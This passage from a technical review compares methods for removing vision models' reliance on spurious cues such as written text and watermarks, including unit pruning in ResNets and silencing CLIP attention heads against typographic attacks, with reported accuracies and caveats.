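The first term is high if a person looking at these regions would probably write $d$. The second term lowers the score of phrases that people write about many different units. A specific phrase can therefore score higher than a vaguer one that is slightly more probable for the same regions. Once every unit has a description, a keyword search can find the text detectors.

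### Deleting text detectors from a ResNet-18

The main experiment imitates a typographic attack. Hernandez and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and wrote the correct class name in the top left corner of half the images. They trained a new ResNet-18 on this data. Each of the 1,000 test images carried a random class name, which was usually wrong. The network's accuracy was 58.8% on these images and 69.9% on images without the misleading text, so a perfect repair would recover roughly 11 percentage points.

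The pruning went as follows:

1. MILAN described 1,024 units, covering the first convolutional layer and the residual blocks.
2. The researchers selected the units whose description contained "text", "word" or "letter". There were 300.
3. They removed each of these units on its own and recorded how far accuracy fell on a validation set, a tenth of the training images that they had held out.
4. They then deleted the units one after another, starting with the one whose removal had cost least.

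Accuracy on the misleading test images was highest after 13 deletions, but a developer would not normally have such images to help decide when to stop. The developer can instead track validation accuracy and stop just before it starts to fall for good, which here meant stopping after eight deletions.

| Edit | Units deleted | Accuracy with random words | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
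| None | 0 | 58.8% | – |
| Text units, stopping point from validation images | 8 | 61.9% | 28% |
| Text units, stopping point from test images | 13 | 63.7% | 44% |

The gain of 3.1 points is the fairer estimate, because the 4.9-point gain comes from using the same images to choose the best point on the curve and to measure the result. Both gains are small (31 and 49 images) and come from a single network. The descriptions did contribute to the improvement, though, because accuracy rose by less than one point when the researchers applied the same ordering to units of every kind. Deleting unimportant units therefore does not by itself explain the improvement.

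### Why most of the reliance remained

Even the better result closed less than half the gap, with only 13 of the 300 text units pruned. The pruning order is probably a large part of the reason. The validation images came from the same source as the training images, so half of them carried the correct class name, and reading it helps the network classify them. A unit that the network relies on heavily for reading text therefore looks important, and the procedure leaves it until last. The stopping rule then ends the pruning at about the point where the network would begin to lose the benefit of the text.

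A developer who already knows the cue could avoid this by scoring the units only on validation images without text, which would measure how much each unit contributes to recognising objects. Removing pure text detectors should then barely affect accuracy on these images, so the developer could prune much further before accuracy fell.

Scoring units one at a time also hides redundancy. Suppose the word "truck" appears on a photograph of an airliner, and three text units each add 2 to the score for "truck". Without them, "airliner" would lead by 3. If any one unit is removed, the other two still add 4, so the prediction stays wrong and each unit seems not to matter. Removing two of them corrects it. With 300 text detectors in a network this small, such overlap seems likely.

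The descriptions may also be wrong. Hernandez and colleagues show an example in which MILAN described a unit that responds to food, instruments and yellow and green animals as "noodle dishes". Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, asked crowd workers to rate descriptions of ResNet-50 units from 1 to 5. MILAN averaged 3.21, while their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, averaged 4.15. A keyword search misses any text detector whose description doesn't mention text, and it wrongly selects units whose top images merely contained some writing.

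### Responding to a cue and using it

A correct description would still leave a problem, because it covers only what excites a unit. The effect on the prediction also depends on what later layers do with the unit's output. In the last hidden layer, deleting unit $i$ lowers the score $y$ for a class by $w_i a_i$. The activation $a_i$ measures the response, and the weight $w_i$ measures how much the class score uses it. To find the part that belongs to the artifact, one can compare an image that has the artifact with the same image without it:

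$$\text{effect of the artifact through unit } i = w_i\,(a_i^{\text{with}} - a_i^{\text{without}}).$$

In earlier layers, the gradient $\partial y/\partial a_i$ replaces $w_i$, and the result is only approximate. The invented units below show how the possible rankings differ.

| Unit | Activation with text | Activation without text | Weight | Fall in score if deleted (image with text) | Effect of the text |
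|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Only unit B is worth deleting, but choosing the unit with the strongest response to text, or the one whose deletion lowers the score most, would miss it. Unit A responds most strongly to text, though deleting it changes nothing, and deleting unit C lowers the score most, though that unit has nothing to do with text.

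Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten land-cover classes. The method uses one model to caption the images that most activate a unit and another to summarise the captions into candidate descriptions, then generates new images for each candidate to test which ones activate the unit. It labelled 41.65% of the units in the network's last block (about 850) "fishing", an odd concept for a land-cover classifier. Deleting all of them left average accuracy at 95.26% and accuracy on each class unchanged to two decimal places.

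Such exact agreement suggests that these units do not activate on satellite images. Bai and colleagues had described them using EuroSAT together with two collections of ordinary photographs, so the units' label could have come from photographs of a kind the classifier never receives in use. If so, the example shows more about choosing images to describe units than about units that detect a cue without influencing predictions. A developer looking for watermark detectors should describe the units using the kind of images the classifier will receive.

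Another 29.74% of the units had descriptions that mentioned pink or purple. Deleting these units cut average accuracy to 24.33%. Accuracy fell to zero on six classes, including forest, pasture and residential areas, but only from 95% to 88.33% on annual crops. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a spurious link between these colours and several classes.

The deletion shows that the network depends on these units, but not that it does so because they respond to pink or purple. They could resemble unit C in the table. Colour may also be legitimate evidence about land cover. The comparison also lacks a control that deletes the same number of units at random, and losing 30% of a block could push the remaining scores towards a few classes regardless of what the units detect. Bai and colleagues ran such a control on another satellite network, where deleting 59% of one layer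 at random reduced performance by less than two points. However, they retrained the final classifier after each deletion, which would repair much of the damage.

A network can also develop a response that was of little use in training. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to examine 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred human faces. They still found 142 units selective for unblurred faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the ordinary images. Finding a unit that detects a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network's predictions depend on that unit.

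*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) examines both what units respond to and how the model uses them. SemanticLens represents each unit by a vector. It takes about 30 images that activate the unit, crops them to the relevant part, runs them through a CLIP-like encoder and averages the results. Since the encoder also handles text, a user can type "watermark" and get the units with the closest vectors. Dreyer and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found such units more or less by chance.

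A second step estimates how much each unit contributed to a prediction by passing the class score backwards through the network. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, this linked a watermark unit to the class "ox". The unit was also highly relevant to "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe", so deleting it to repair one of these classes would also change the other three.

A cue that the network uses may have little effect alone. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of palm trees, carts and people of Indian appearance, all of which accompany oxen in the training data. When a picture contained only one of these, the network's "ox" score separated real oxen from the generated images almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. These cues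 are part of the scene rather than artifacts, but a watermark could combine with them in the same way, so testing a watermark unit only on plain backgrounds might understate its influence.

### Removing text filters from CLIP

Deletion worked much better in a study of CLIP. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Some of ImageNet's garbage-truck photographs have a text logo in the lower left corner, and heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on it. When the researchers pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test images, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of the errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. For classifiers built on two encoders trained without captions, accuracy fell by 0.3 points or less.

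In one of the encoder's first layers, they then deleted the feature maps (the outputs of individual filters) that responded most to text.

| Feature maps deleted | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

A single map accounted for almost three quarters of the loss, and deleting five removed nearly all of it without lowering clean accuracy. With 20 deleted, the logo still made no difference, but accuracy was about four points lower on both sets. The gap between the two columns therefore can't be used alone to decide when to stop deleting maps, because it stays at zero while the encoder gets worse.

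Kauffmann and colleagues ranked the maps by how strongly they responded to the artifact rather than by how much the classifier used them, and this was evidently good enough here. This may be because the layer is so early in the network, where only a few filters may carry the strokes of a logo, whereas a later layer can hold many units that each carry part of the information. The cue was also weaker than in the MILAN experiment, where half the training images in every class displayed the correct label.

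The test was narrow. The improvement from 80.5% to 85.0% is 18 images, all of trucks, and the pasted logo looked like the one in the training data. Filters in an early layer contribute to everything the encoder recognises, but the researchers report the pruned encoder's results only on trucks, although they also studied 16 classes of fish. It is also unclear how well the pruned encoder still reads text. In CLIP's transformer versions, it is more natural to silence the attention heads that carry information about text.

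Kauffmann and colleagues make a good practical argument for editing the encoder instead of the classifier on top of it. Many classifiers can share one encoder, so repairing each classifier separately would repeat the work for every new task. In their other example, a COVID-19 classifier built on a medical version of CLIP was 88.6% accurate overall, but the encoder represented X-rays as similar because of written annotations on them. On images from the more varied of its two sources, the classifier wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy cases. The main results do not include a pruned version of this model, so it is unknown whether pruning would have helped.

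### Shrinking whatever clean images do not need

The methods so far require someone to have found the artifact. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) consider a developer who downloads a trained network, has a modest set of clean images and sees nothing wrong with the network's predictions or heatmaps on them. The network could still contain an artifact detector, because no clean image would activate it. They therefore weaken every unit that the network does not need for the clean images.

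In its simplest form, the method looks for a new weight $w$ that preserves what unit $i$ passes on for clean images, while a penalty $\lambda$ pulls the weight towards zero:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[(a_i w - a_i w_{\text{old}})^2\big] + \lambda w^2 .$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the clean images. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = c_i\, w_{\text{old}}, \qquad c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda} .$$

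With $\lambda = 1$, the outgoing weights of a unit whose squared activation averages 9 shrink to 90% of their original size. If the average is 0.1, they shrink to 9%, and if the unit never activates, they become zero. The method therefore removes a watermark detector that never fires on clean images, even if no one has identified it. Some defences against planted triggers use the same idea. Because the method can only weaken connections, it cannot introduce a new shortcut, as retraining on a small set of images might.

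The rule fails if the same unit also serves a legitimate purpose, because clean images also activate it. Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed a second version that works on combinations of units. It finds the directions in which the activations for clean images vary (their principal components) and shrinks activations along the directions where that variation is small.

They tested both versions on the carton watermark. They had found this watermark, together with a web address, in 43.8% of ImageNet's carton images. The network had to tell cartons from crates, envelopes or packets, first without the artifact and then with it on every test image. They also tested a grey frame around photographs of mountain bikes, coloured patches beside skin lesions, and a three-pixel mark on handwritten digits. They supplied 700 clean images for each class, repeating some if the class had fewer than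 700. They chose the strongest pruning that reduced validation accuracy by no more than 5%.

The digit classifier lost about 30% of its accuracy when the mark appeared on every image, and pruning restored almost all of it. On the skin lesions, the version of pruning based on combinations was the only method to raise accuracy on marked images by more than ten points, and it did so without lowering accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning on the same clean images left accuracy on marked images almost unchanged, because a few hundred images per class without the mark provided little training signal against relying on it.

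The same version was also the most robust on two of the three carton tasks, but retraining did better at separating cartons from envelopes. On the mountain bikes, no method improved accuracy on framed images. The frame had lowered accuracy only slightly, and the repair lost about as much accuracy as it gained.

Linhardt and colleagues also used the digits to study which artifacts suit the deletion of single units. They compared the activations $a$ before and after adding an artifact and measured how concentrated the change $\Delta a$ was:

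$$\frac{\lVert \Delta a \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta a \rVert_1} .$$

The ratio is 1 if only one unit changes, and $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the change is spread evenly over $n$ units. The small mark produced a concentrated change, and shrinking single units removed its influence. Blurring the digits or shifting their colour changed many units slightly, and shrinking single units then lowered accuracy. Only the version based on combinations of units did well on all of these artifacts. Deleting single units is therefore more promising for a watermark or a printed label than for an acquisition artifact that affects the whole image, such as blur or a colour cast.

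The main drawback of pruning is lower accuracy on rare but legitimate cases. In a classifier for blond hair, the original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against it. Pruning weakened this link, and the network then correctly identified more of the blond people among men and among people wearing neckties. But it identified fewer of those in hats or in blurred photographs. Hair is hard to see in such pictures, and the network had probably been relying on weaker clues, such as make-up, that were not needed to classify the clean images and so were pruned. A developer who knows the artifact can more easily avoid this loss of accuracy, because images with the artifact show directly which units to prune.

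### Searching for a subnetwork

*Out of spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) describes a method that also works without a named artifact, but deletes individual weights instead of whole units. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert suggest that a trained network contains a smaller network that relies only on the object, and that a suitable search can find it.

Their search starts from the vectors that the network produces just before its last layer. If the network relies on a shortcut, images that share the shortcut should have similar vectors. On a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was again to recognise blond hair, automatic clustering grouped the images by gender slightly more cleanly than by hair colour, even though the network had never received gender labels. Le and colleagues therefore treat each cluster as a possible shortcut. They freeze the weights $w_i$ and learn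 for each one a score $\pi_i$ that determines whether to keep it, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha \sum_i \pi_i + \beta L_{\text{contrast}} .$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second favours keeping few weights. The third draws together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster, which makes the suspected shortcut less useful. About half of the weights remain. A few rounds of ordinary training then adjust them on roughly a tenth of the training images, with equal numbers from each class.

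The most relevant test used skin lesions. Of the 17,881 benign training images, 8,349 showed a coloured patch, while none of the 2,513 malignant ones did. The worst group was therefore malignant lesions with a patch, which the researchers created for testing by adding patches digitally. Accuracy on this group rose from 34.4% to 75.1%, while average accuracy fell from 86.9% to 86.1%. A method that retrained the last layer reached 77.7%, but it needed labelled examples of the missing group, which the search did not.

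It is less clear that the deletion was responsible. Le and colleagues tested the components of their method separately on the portraits, using a ResNet-18 whose worst-group accuracy was 50.2% before any repair.

| Steps applied | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Deletion only | 43.7% |
| Brief retraining only | 78.9% |
| Deletion, then brief retraining | 89.6% |

Deleting weights alone slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. Retraining the whole network on the balanced subset accounted for most of the improvement, and deleting weights first added another 11 points. Le and colleagues take their results as evidence that a shortcut-free subnetwork already exists inside the trained one. The table fits a more modest reading, that deletion leaves a network that is easier to retrain. The complete method is also not a direct edit, because retraining adjusts all the remaining weights.

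## Silencing the attention heads that read text

Pruning worked best in CLIP's ResNet-50, where a few early filters carried most of the information about a text logo. In CLIP's vision transformers, the late attention heads that pass information about written words to the class token seem to be a similar bottleneck. Silencing them could weaken typographic attacks regardless of the word used, whereas the "iPod" rewrite targeted only that word.

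### How heads write to the class token

CLIP compares only the final class token with the captions, so a written word can change the prediction only by changing that token. Because the feed-forward layers process each vector separately, information can pass from an image patch to the class token only through an attention head.

If $z_0$ is the class token and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are the patch tokens (the vectors for the image patches), head $h$ adds this vector to the class token:

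$$o_h = \sum_{j=0}^{N} a_{h,j}\, W_h z_j .$$

The attention weights $a_{h,j}$ add up to 1 and set how much the head takes from each token, while the matrix $W_h$ sets which information it passes on. The head also writes to every patch token, using different attention weights for each.

Because each layer adds its output to the existing tokens, the final class token is a sum of contributions from all the layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured which contributions matter by replacing them with their averages over many images, which removes anything specific to one image. Replacing the contributions of all the feed-forward layers at once lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Replacing those of the attention layers had little effect until the last four were included.

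They then looked for short descriptions that best explained how each head's output varied. For one late head in ViT-L, a mid-sized model, the top five descriptions were all of the form "A photo with the letter V". Other heads specialised in colours, shapes or places.

Gandelsman and colleagues also showed that removing heads can reduce reliance on a cue. They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where classifiers tend to rely on the background. Removing the direct contributions of the location heads raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so the choice of heads mattered. The gain was much smaller in the larger ViT-H, from 37.2% to 43.3%. They did not try removing the head for letters.

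### Finding the heads

*Dyslexify* began by locating the layers where information about text enters the class token. The researchers typed a wrong class name at a random place on images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. After each layer, they trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take only the class token as input. One predicted the object and the other the typed word.

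The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the network. The word probe's accuracy stayed low in the early layers, climbed sharply in the second half and ended above 99% in every model. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, while feed-forward layers tended to lower it. A probe can detect information that CLIP never uses, so these results show where to search but not which heads cause errors.

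To rank the heads, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs, covering the lowest two rows of patches. The Typographic Attention Score of head $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(t)\, A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)},$$

where $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t$ of image $x$, and $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 for patches with text and 0 for the rest. Each fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that goes to the text. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a head that attended evenly would have a share of one seventh. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network.

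The score has a weakness, because the text was always at the bottom. A head that favours the bottom edge of any image would also score highly. The next step filters out such heads by testing what happens without them:

1. Take the heads in order of their score, highest first.
2. Silence the next head together with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on ordinary images and on images with a misleading word.
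3. Skip the head if accuracy on the misleading images does not improve.
4. Otherwise add it to the list, unless accuracy on ordinary images would end up at least one percentage point below the original model's. In that case, stop the search.
5. Also stop after ten skips in a row.

This search uses no gradients, but it needs labelled images and many test runs. On all of ImageNet-100's training images, it took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L.

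The edit zeroes a chosen head's contribution to the class token but keeps its contributions to the patch tokens. Zeroing the head's outgoing weights instead would silence it for every token, which could change the information later heads receive from the patches. The two methods give the same prediction only in the last layer, because CLIP does not use the patch tokens after that. A developer who uses this edit has to change the code that runs the network as well as the list of active heads.

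### Evidence that the heads cause the errors

Attention weights must add up to 1 even when an image contains nothing relevant to the head. The chosen heads seem to handle this by placing their attention on the class token itself when there is no text. The researchers used this to test causation. In the chosen heads, they fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ and rescaled the rest:

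$$a'_0 = \alpha, \qquad a'_j = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k} \quad (j \geq 1).$$

Raising $\alpha$ made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This is better evidence than the probe results, because the researchers changed only how much these heads took from the patches, and the predictions changed in both directions.

They also examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, about halfway through the network. Its attention to patches was generally higher on images with added words. On the original images, the attention values formed two clusters, and the researchers found incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags in the higher one. Attention separated the original images from those with added words fairly well, with an AUC of 0.887. That figure may understate how well the head detects text, since some of the originals also contain text.

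This suggests that the heads that typographic attacks exploit also respond to the watermarks in real training data. But the researchers inspected those images by eye and did not test whether silencing the head stops a watermark from changing a prediction. The carton watermark would be an obvious case to test.

### Results by model size

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the edit. RTA-100 has 1,000 images of objects with a misleading word on a sticky note, and Disentangling has 180 of the same kind.

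| Model | Heads silenced | RTA-100 | Disentangling | ImageNet-100 with typed words | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 56.3 → 68.3 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 53.1 → 68.3 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 50.0 → 62.0 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
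| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.0 → 72.9 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

On ImageNet-100, the edit recovered between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to typed words. Deleting text units from the ResNet-18 had recovered 44% at most. The search used only typed words, but the edit also helped with the sticky notes. On PAINT, a third set, it raised accuracy by 15 to 22 points. The gains show no clear trend with model size. On Disentangling, they range from 9 points for ViT-G to 31 for ViT-B.

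Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by at most 0.7 points. The search capped the loss on this type of image at one point, so the other datasets are a fairer test. ViT-L had the largest losses on those datasets, at 1.7 points on types of aircraft and 1.2 on types of food.

The researchers report that the largest share of heads they silenced in any model was 10.1%, in ViT-L. This figure is based on 288 heads, with 12 in each of 24 layers. But Gandelsman and colleagues count 64 heads in ViT-L's last four layers. That is 16 per layer, or 384 in total, so the true share is probably 7.6%. By either count, a small minority of the heads accounts for most of the damage.

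### A model for diagnosing melanoma

The researchers also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for diagnosing skin lesions. They typed misleading diagnoses onto images from four collections and used one of these, ISIC2019, to choose which heads to silence.

| Collection | Ordinary images | With misleading text | With misleading text, after the edit | Ordinary images, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
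| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% | 40.2% |

The attack lowered accuracy by about 22 points on each of the first two collections. On the Melanoma collection, the edit recovered 19.3 of those points. It recovered a smaller share on the last two, where the model chooses among seven or eight diagnoses and was already inaccurate before the attack. ISIC2019 includes images from BCN20k and HAM10k, so those results are not independent of the search.

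Accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly in two collections and by 4.5 points on HAM10k. The HAM10k result might mean that the model had been relying on incidental text, but nobody has checked. The test shows that a medical model inherits CLIP's weakness. Because the researchers added all the misleading text afterwards, the test does not show whether the edit removes a text cue the model learned from its own medical images.

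### What happens to legitimate reading

A head that transmits misleading words also transmits useful ones. To measure how much silencing these heads impairs reading, the researchers tested how well the models could match pictures of single words to the right word in a list.

| Model | Short list, before → after | Longer list, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% → 25.0% | 29.2% → 11.4% |
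| ViT-L | 65.8% → 35.5% | 35.8% → 15.3% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% → 51.3% | 35.0% → 26.4% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% → 51.4% | 37.3% → 27.3% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% → 54.5% | 45.1% → 29.4% |

The losses range from about 9 to 30 points, far more than the loss in clean accuracy on objects. Testing on ImageNet-100 therefore misses the main side effect, because few of its classes require reading. *Dyslexify* warns against using these models where text recognition is useful. A classifier for packaged food or road signs could easily lose more from the edit than it gains.

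The table also shows that the edit is incomplete. The larger models still chose the right word from the short list more than half the time, so a good deal of information about the text must still reach the class token through other heads. This may explain why many attacks still succeed after the edit.

### Defences that leave the image encoder alone

Some users may not need to edit the encoder. They can instead use a separate detector to find text in the image and blur it before CLIP processes the image. An appendix to *Dyslexify* compares the two approaches, and blurring did better than silencing heads on typed ImageNet-100 images at every model size. The difference was about 2 points for ViT-B and ViT-bigG and 11 for ViT-G. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original.

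Blurring has to run on every image, while silencing heads requires choosing them only once and adds no further computation. Typed words on a photograph are also easy for a text detector to find, and the researchers do not report how well blurring works on the sticky notes. Still, the blurring result is a serious practical objection to silencing heads. If someone only needs protection from visible text, blurring may work better, and they can turn it off when they want the model to read text.

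Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed the captions instead. They learned a single new word vector and placed it before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog", leaving the image and text encoders unchanged. Training rewarded correct labels on images with misleading words, and predictions on ordinary images that matched those from the original captions. Average accuracy on three sets of real attacks rose from 46.8% to 64.5%. On ten collections of ordinary images, it fell from 61.6% to 60.9%, or to 55.4% when training left out the matching requirement.

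This approach suits systems that have already computed and stored millions of image vectors, because only the captions change. A second vector, trained with a different CLIP model, also made a CLIP-based object detector more robust to misleading words without changing the detector. But the image vector still contains the misleading word, so the method cannot help a system that uses image vectors without captions.

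*Dyslexify* compared silencing heads with the learned prefix on ViT-L, and the better method depended on the dataset. Silencing heads scored higher on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% against 71.8%), but the learned prefix scored much higher on Disentangling (82.8% against 60.6%).

### Choosing heads by what they transmit

A head can attend strongly to text without passing on information about it, so Liu and colleagues examined what each head adds to the class token. For every head in the last fifth of the network, they trained a dictionary, which is a large set of features that describes the head's output using only a few features at a time. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but each feature belongs to only one head, so they can choose which heads to silence by looking at their features.

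Their first method for selecting heads needs no labels and no added text. For each feature, they collect the $n$ images that activate it most and calculate how similar CLIP's vectors $e_i$ for those images are:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images all look alike, while a feature for text scores low because its images might be as different as a book cover, a shop sign and a camera lens. The researchers average the scores of all the features in a head, then silence any head whose average is more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer.

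The second method uses images with text in a known position. Let $g_j$ be how strongly the information from token $j$ supports a feature, and let $a_j$ be the attention to that token. The head's total support for the feature is $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$. A slight increase in the raw attention score $s_j$, from which the network computes $a_j$, changes this total by

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b).$$

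Suppose a text patch gets attention 0.6 and has $g = 1$, while an object patch gets attention 0.4 and has $g = 3$. Then $b = 1.8$, and the derivatives are $-0.48$ for the text and $+0.48$ for the object. The Typographic Attention Score would give this head a text share of 60%, even though more attention to the text would weaken the feature. Liu and colleagues keep only positive derivatives, average them separately over the text patches and the other patches, and compute the text's share of the sum of the two averages. That share is zero in this example.

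Setting $\alpha = 1$ silences the selected heads by moving all of the class token's attention onto itself. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged across five sizes of CLIP. For the last column, an image-editing model added misleading words to the images in seven styles, including neon signs, engraved plates and watermarks.

| Method | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
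|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Learned prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| *Dyslexify*, run again | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| *Dyslexify*, original results | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The largest improvement is on Disentangling, where choosing heads by clarity raised accuracy from 45.6% to 82.4%, compared with 63.7% for *Dyslexify*. *Dyslexify* originally reached 70.7% with more data for its search, so this comparison overstates the difference. The test sets also seem to differ, because the percentages for individual models fit 160 images for the new methods but 180 for *Dyslexify*. The smaller set is probably harder, since unedited models averaged 45.6% on it and about 51% on the larger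 one. The difference in test sets is therefore unlikely to explain the new methods' advantage. On PAINT, however, the original *Dyslexify* results remain the best.

As a control, Liu and colleagues silenced 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each as large as the set chosen by clarity. On the generated text, the average effect ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, but silencing some random sets raised accuracy by more than 16 points. A single improvement after silencing some heads is therefore weak evidence that those heads carry text. Silencing the heads chosen by clarity improved accuracy more than silencing the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. It also reduced clean accuracy far less than silencing random heads, which lowered it by 4 to 12 points on average.

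The dictionaries may not be essential. The same group's *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* replaces the learned features with random directions in each head's output and scores them in much the same way. This method takes less than a minute per model and averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 and 78.7% on Disentangling. But only a dictionary makes it possible to choose heads without any added text, because the clarity score requires features that respond to recognisable groups of images.

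That option can fail when the same few words appear on many of the images used for scoring, because CLIP gives those images similar vectors and a text feature then looks like a feature for one kind of object. When the images shared a set of five words, the correlation between the clarity ranking and the measured effect of silencing each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H. A collection full of one supplier's watermark could cause the same failure. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, avoided the problem.

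### Silencing heads only when they fire

Silencing a head for every image also removes whatever it contributes to images without text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a condition. They measure the size of the head's contribution to the class token, $\varphi(x) = \lVert o_h(x) \rVert$, and find its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary images. The head is then silent for image $x$ only if

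$$\frac{\varphi(x) - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta .$$

For heads chosen by clarity, adding the condition reduced the average clean loss from 1.0 to 0.2 points. The largest loss, in ViT-bigG, fell from 2.9 to 0.4 points. (On the full set of test images, ViT-bigG's loss before adding the condition was 3.3 points.) But the condition also weakened protection, lowering average accuracy on Disentangling from 82.4% to 76.8%.

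The conditional version is also no longer label-free, because the researchers chose $\theta$ using labelled images with misleading text. It also would not protect legitimate reading. A road sign activates the same heads as a misleading note, so the model would lose the text even when the task depends on reading it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edit may harm reading but leave measuring the loss to future work.

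### Unfamiliar text and other uses of the encoder

The selected heads seem to respond to the form of writing rather than its meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled characters, the text attribution method ranked the heads in almost the same order in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.98) and in a similar order in ViT-H (0.79). Silencing these heads should therefore also work on words that weren't used to select them. The selection is less specific to text in ViT-B, where solid and blank borders also gave a fairly accurate ranking, so some of the heads selected there may respond to the edges of an image.

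Text in an unusual form could still mislead the edited model. Liu and colleagues list extreme warping, very low contrast and handwriting as untested, although much of the text in their test sets is on sticky notes. An attacker might also look for text that reaches the class token through heads the edit left active. *Dyslexify* does not test this, on the grounds that typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot optimise them with gradients. But an attacker could try many fonts, sizes and positions and keep whichever works best.

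The larger limitation is that both edits protect only the class token, while LLaVA and many other systems pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model. The token for a patch that shows part of a word contains information about the text before any attention head moves it, so blocking the path to the class token doesn't remove that information from the patch token. *Dyslexify* acknowledges this limitation but does not measure its effect.

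Liu and colleagues tried a stronger edit on such systems, setting the selected heads' entire output to zero for every token. Gemma-3 12B answered 94.6% of questions correctly on images without misleading text. On the easiest set with misleading text, it scored 49.9% before the edit and 52.3% after. Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 74.1% to 75.8%, while InternVL3.5 8B hardly changed. On the easy and medium questions, silencing random heads in Gemma worked about as well as silencing the selected ones.

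## Changing only the last layer's weights

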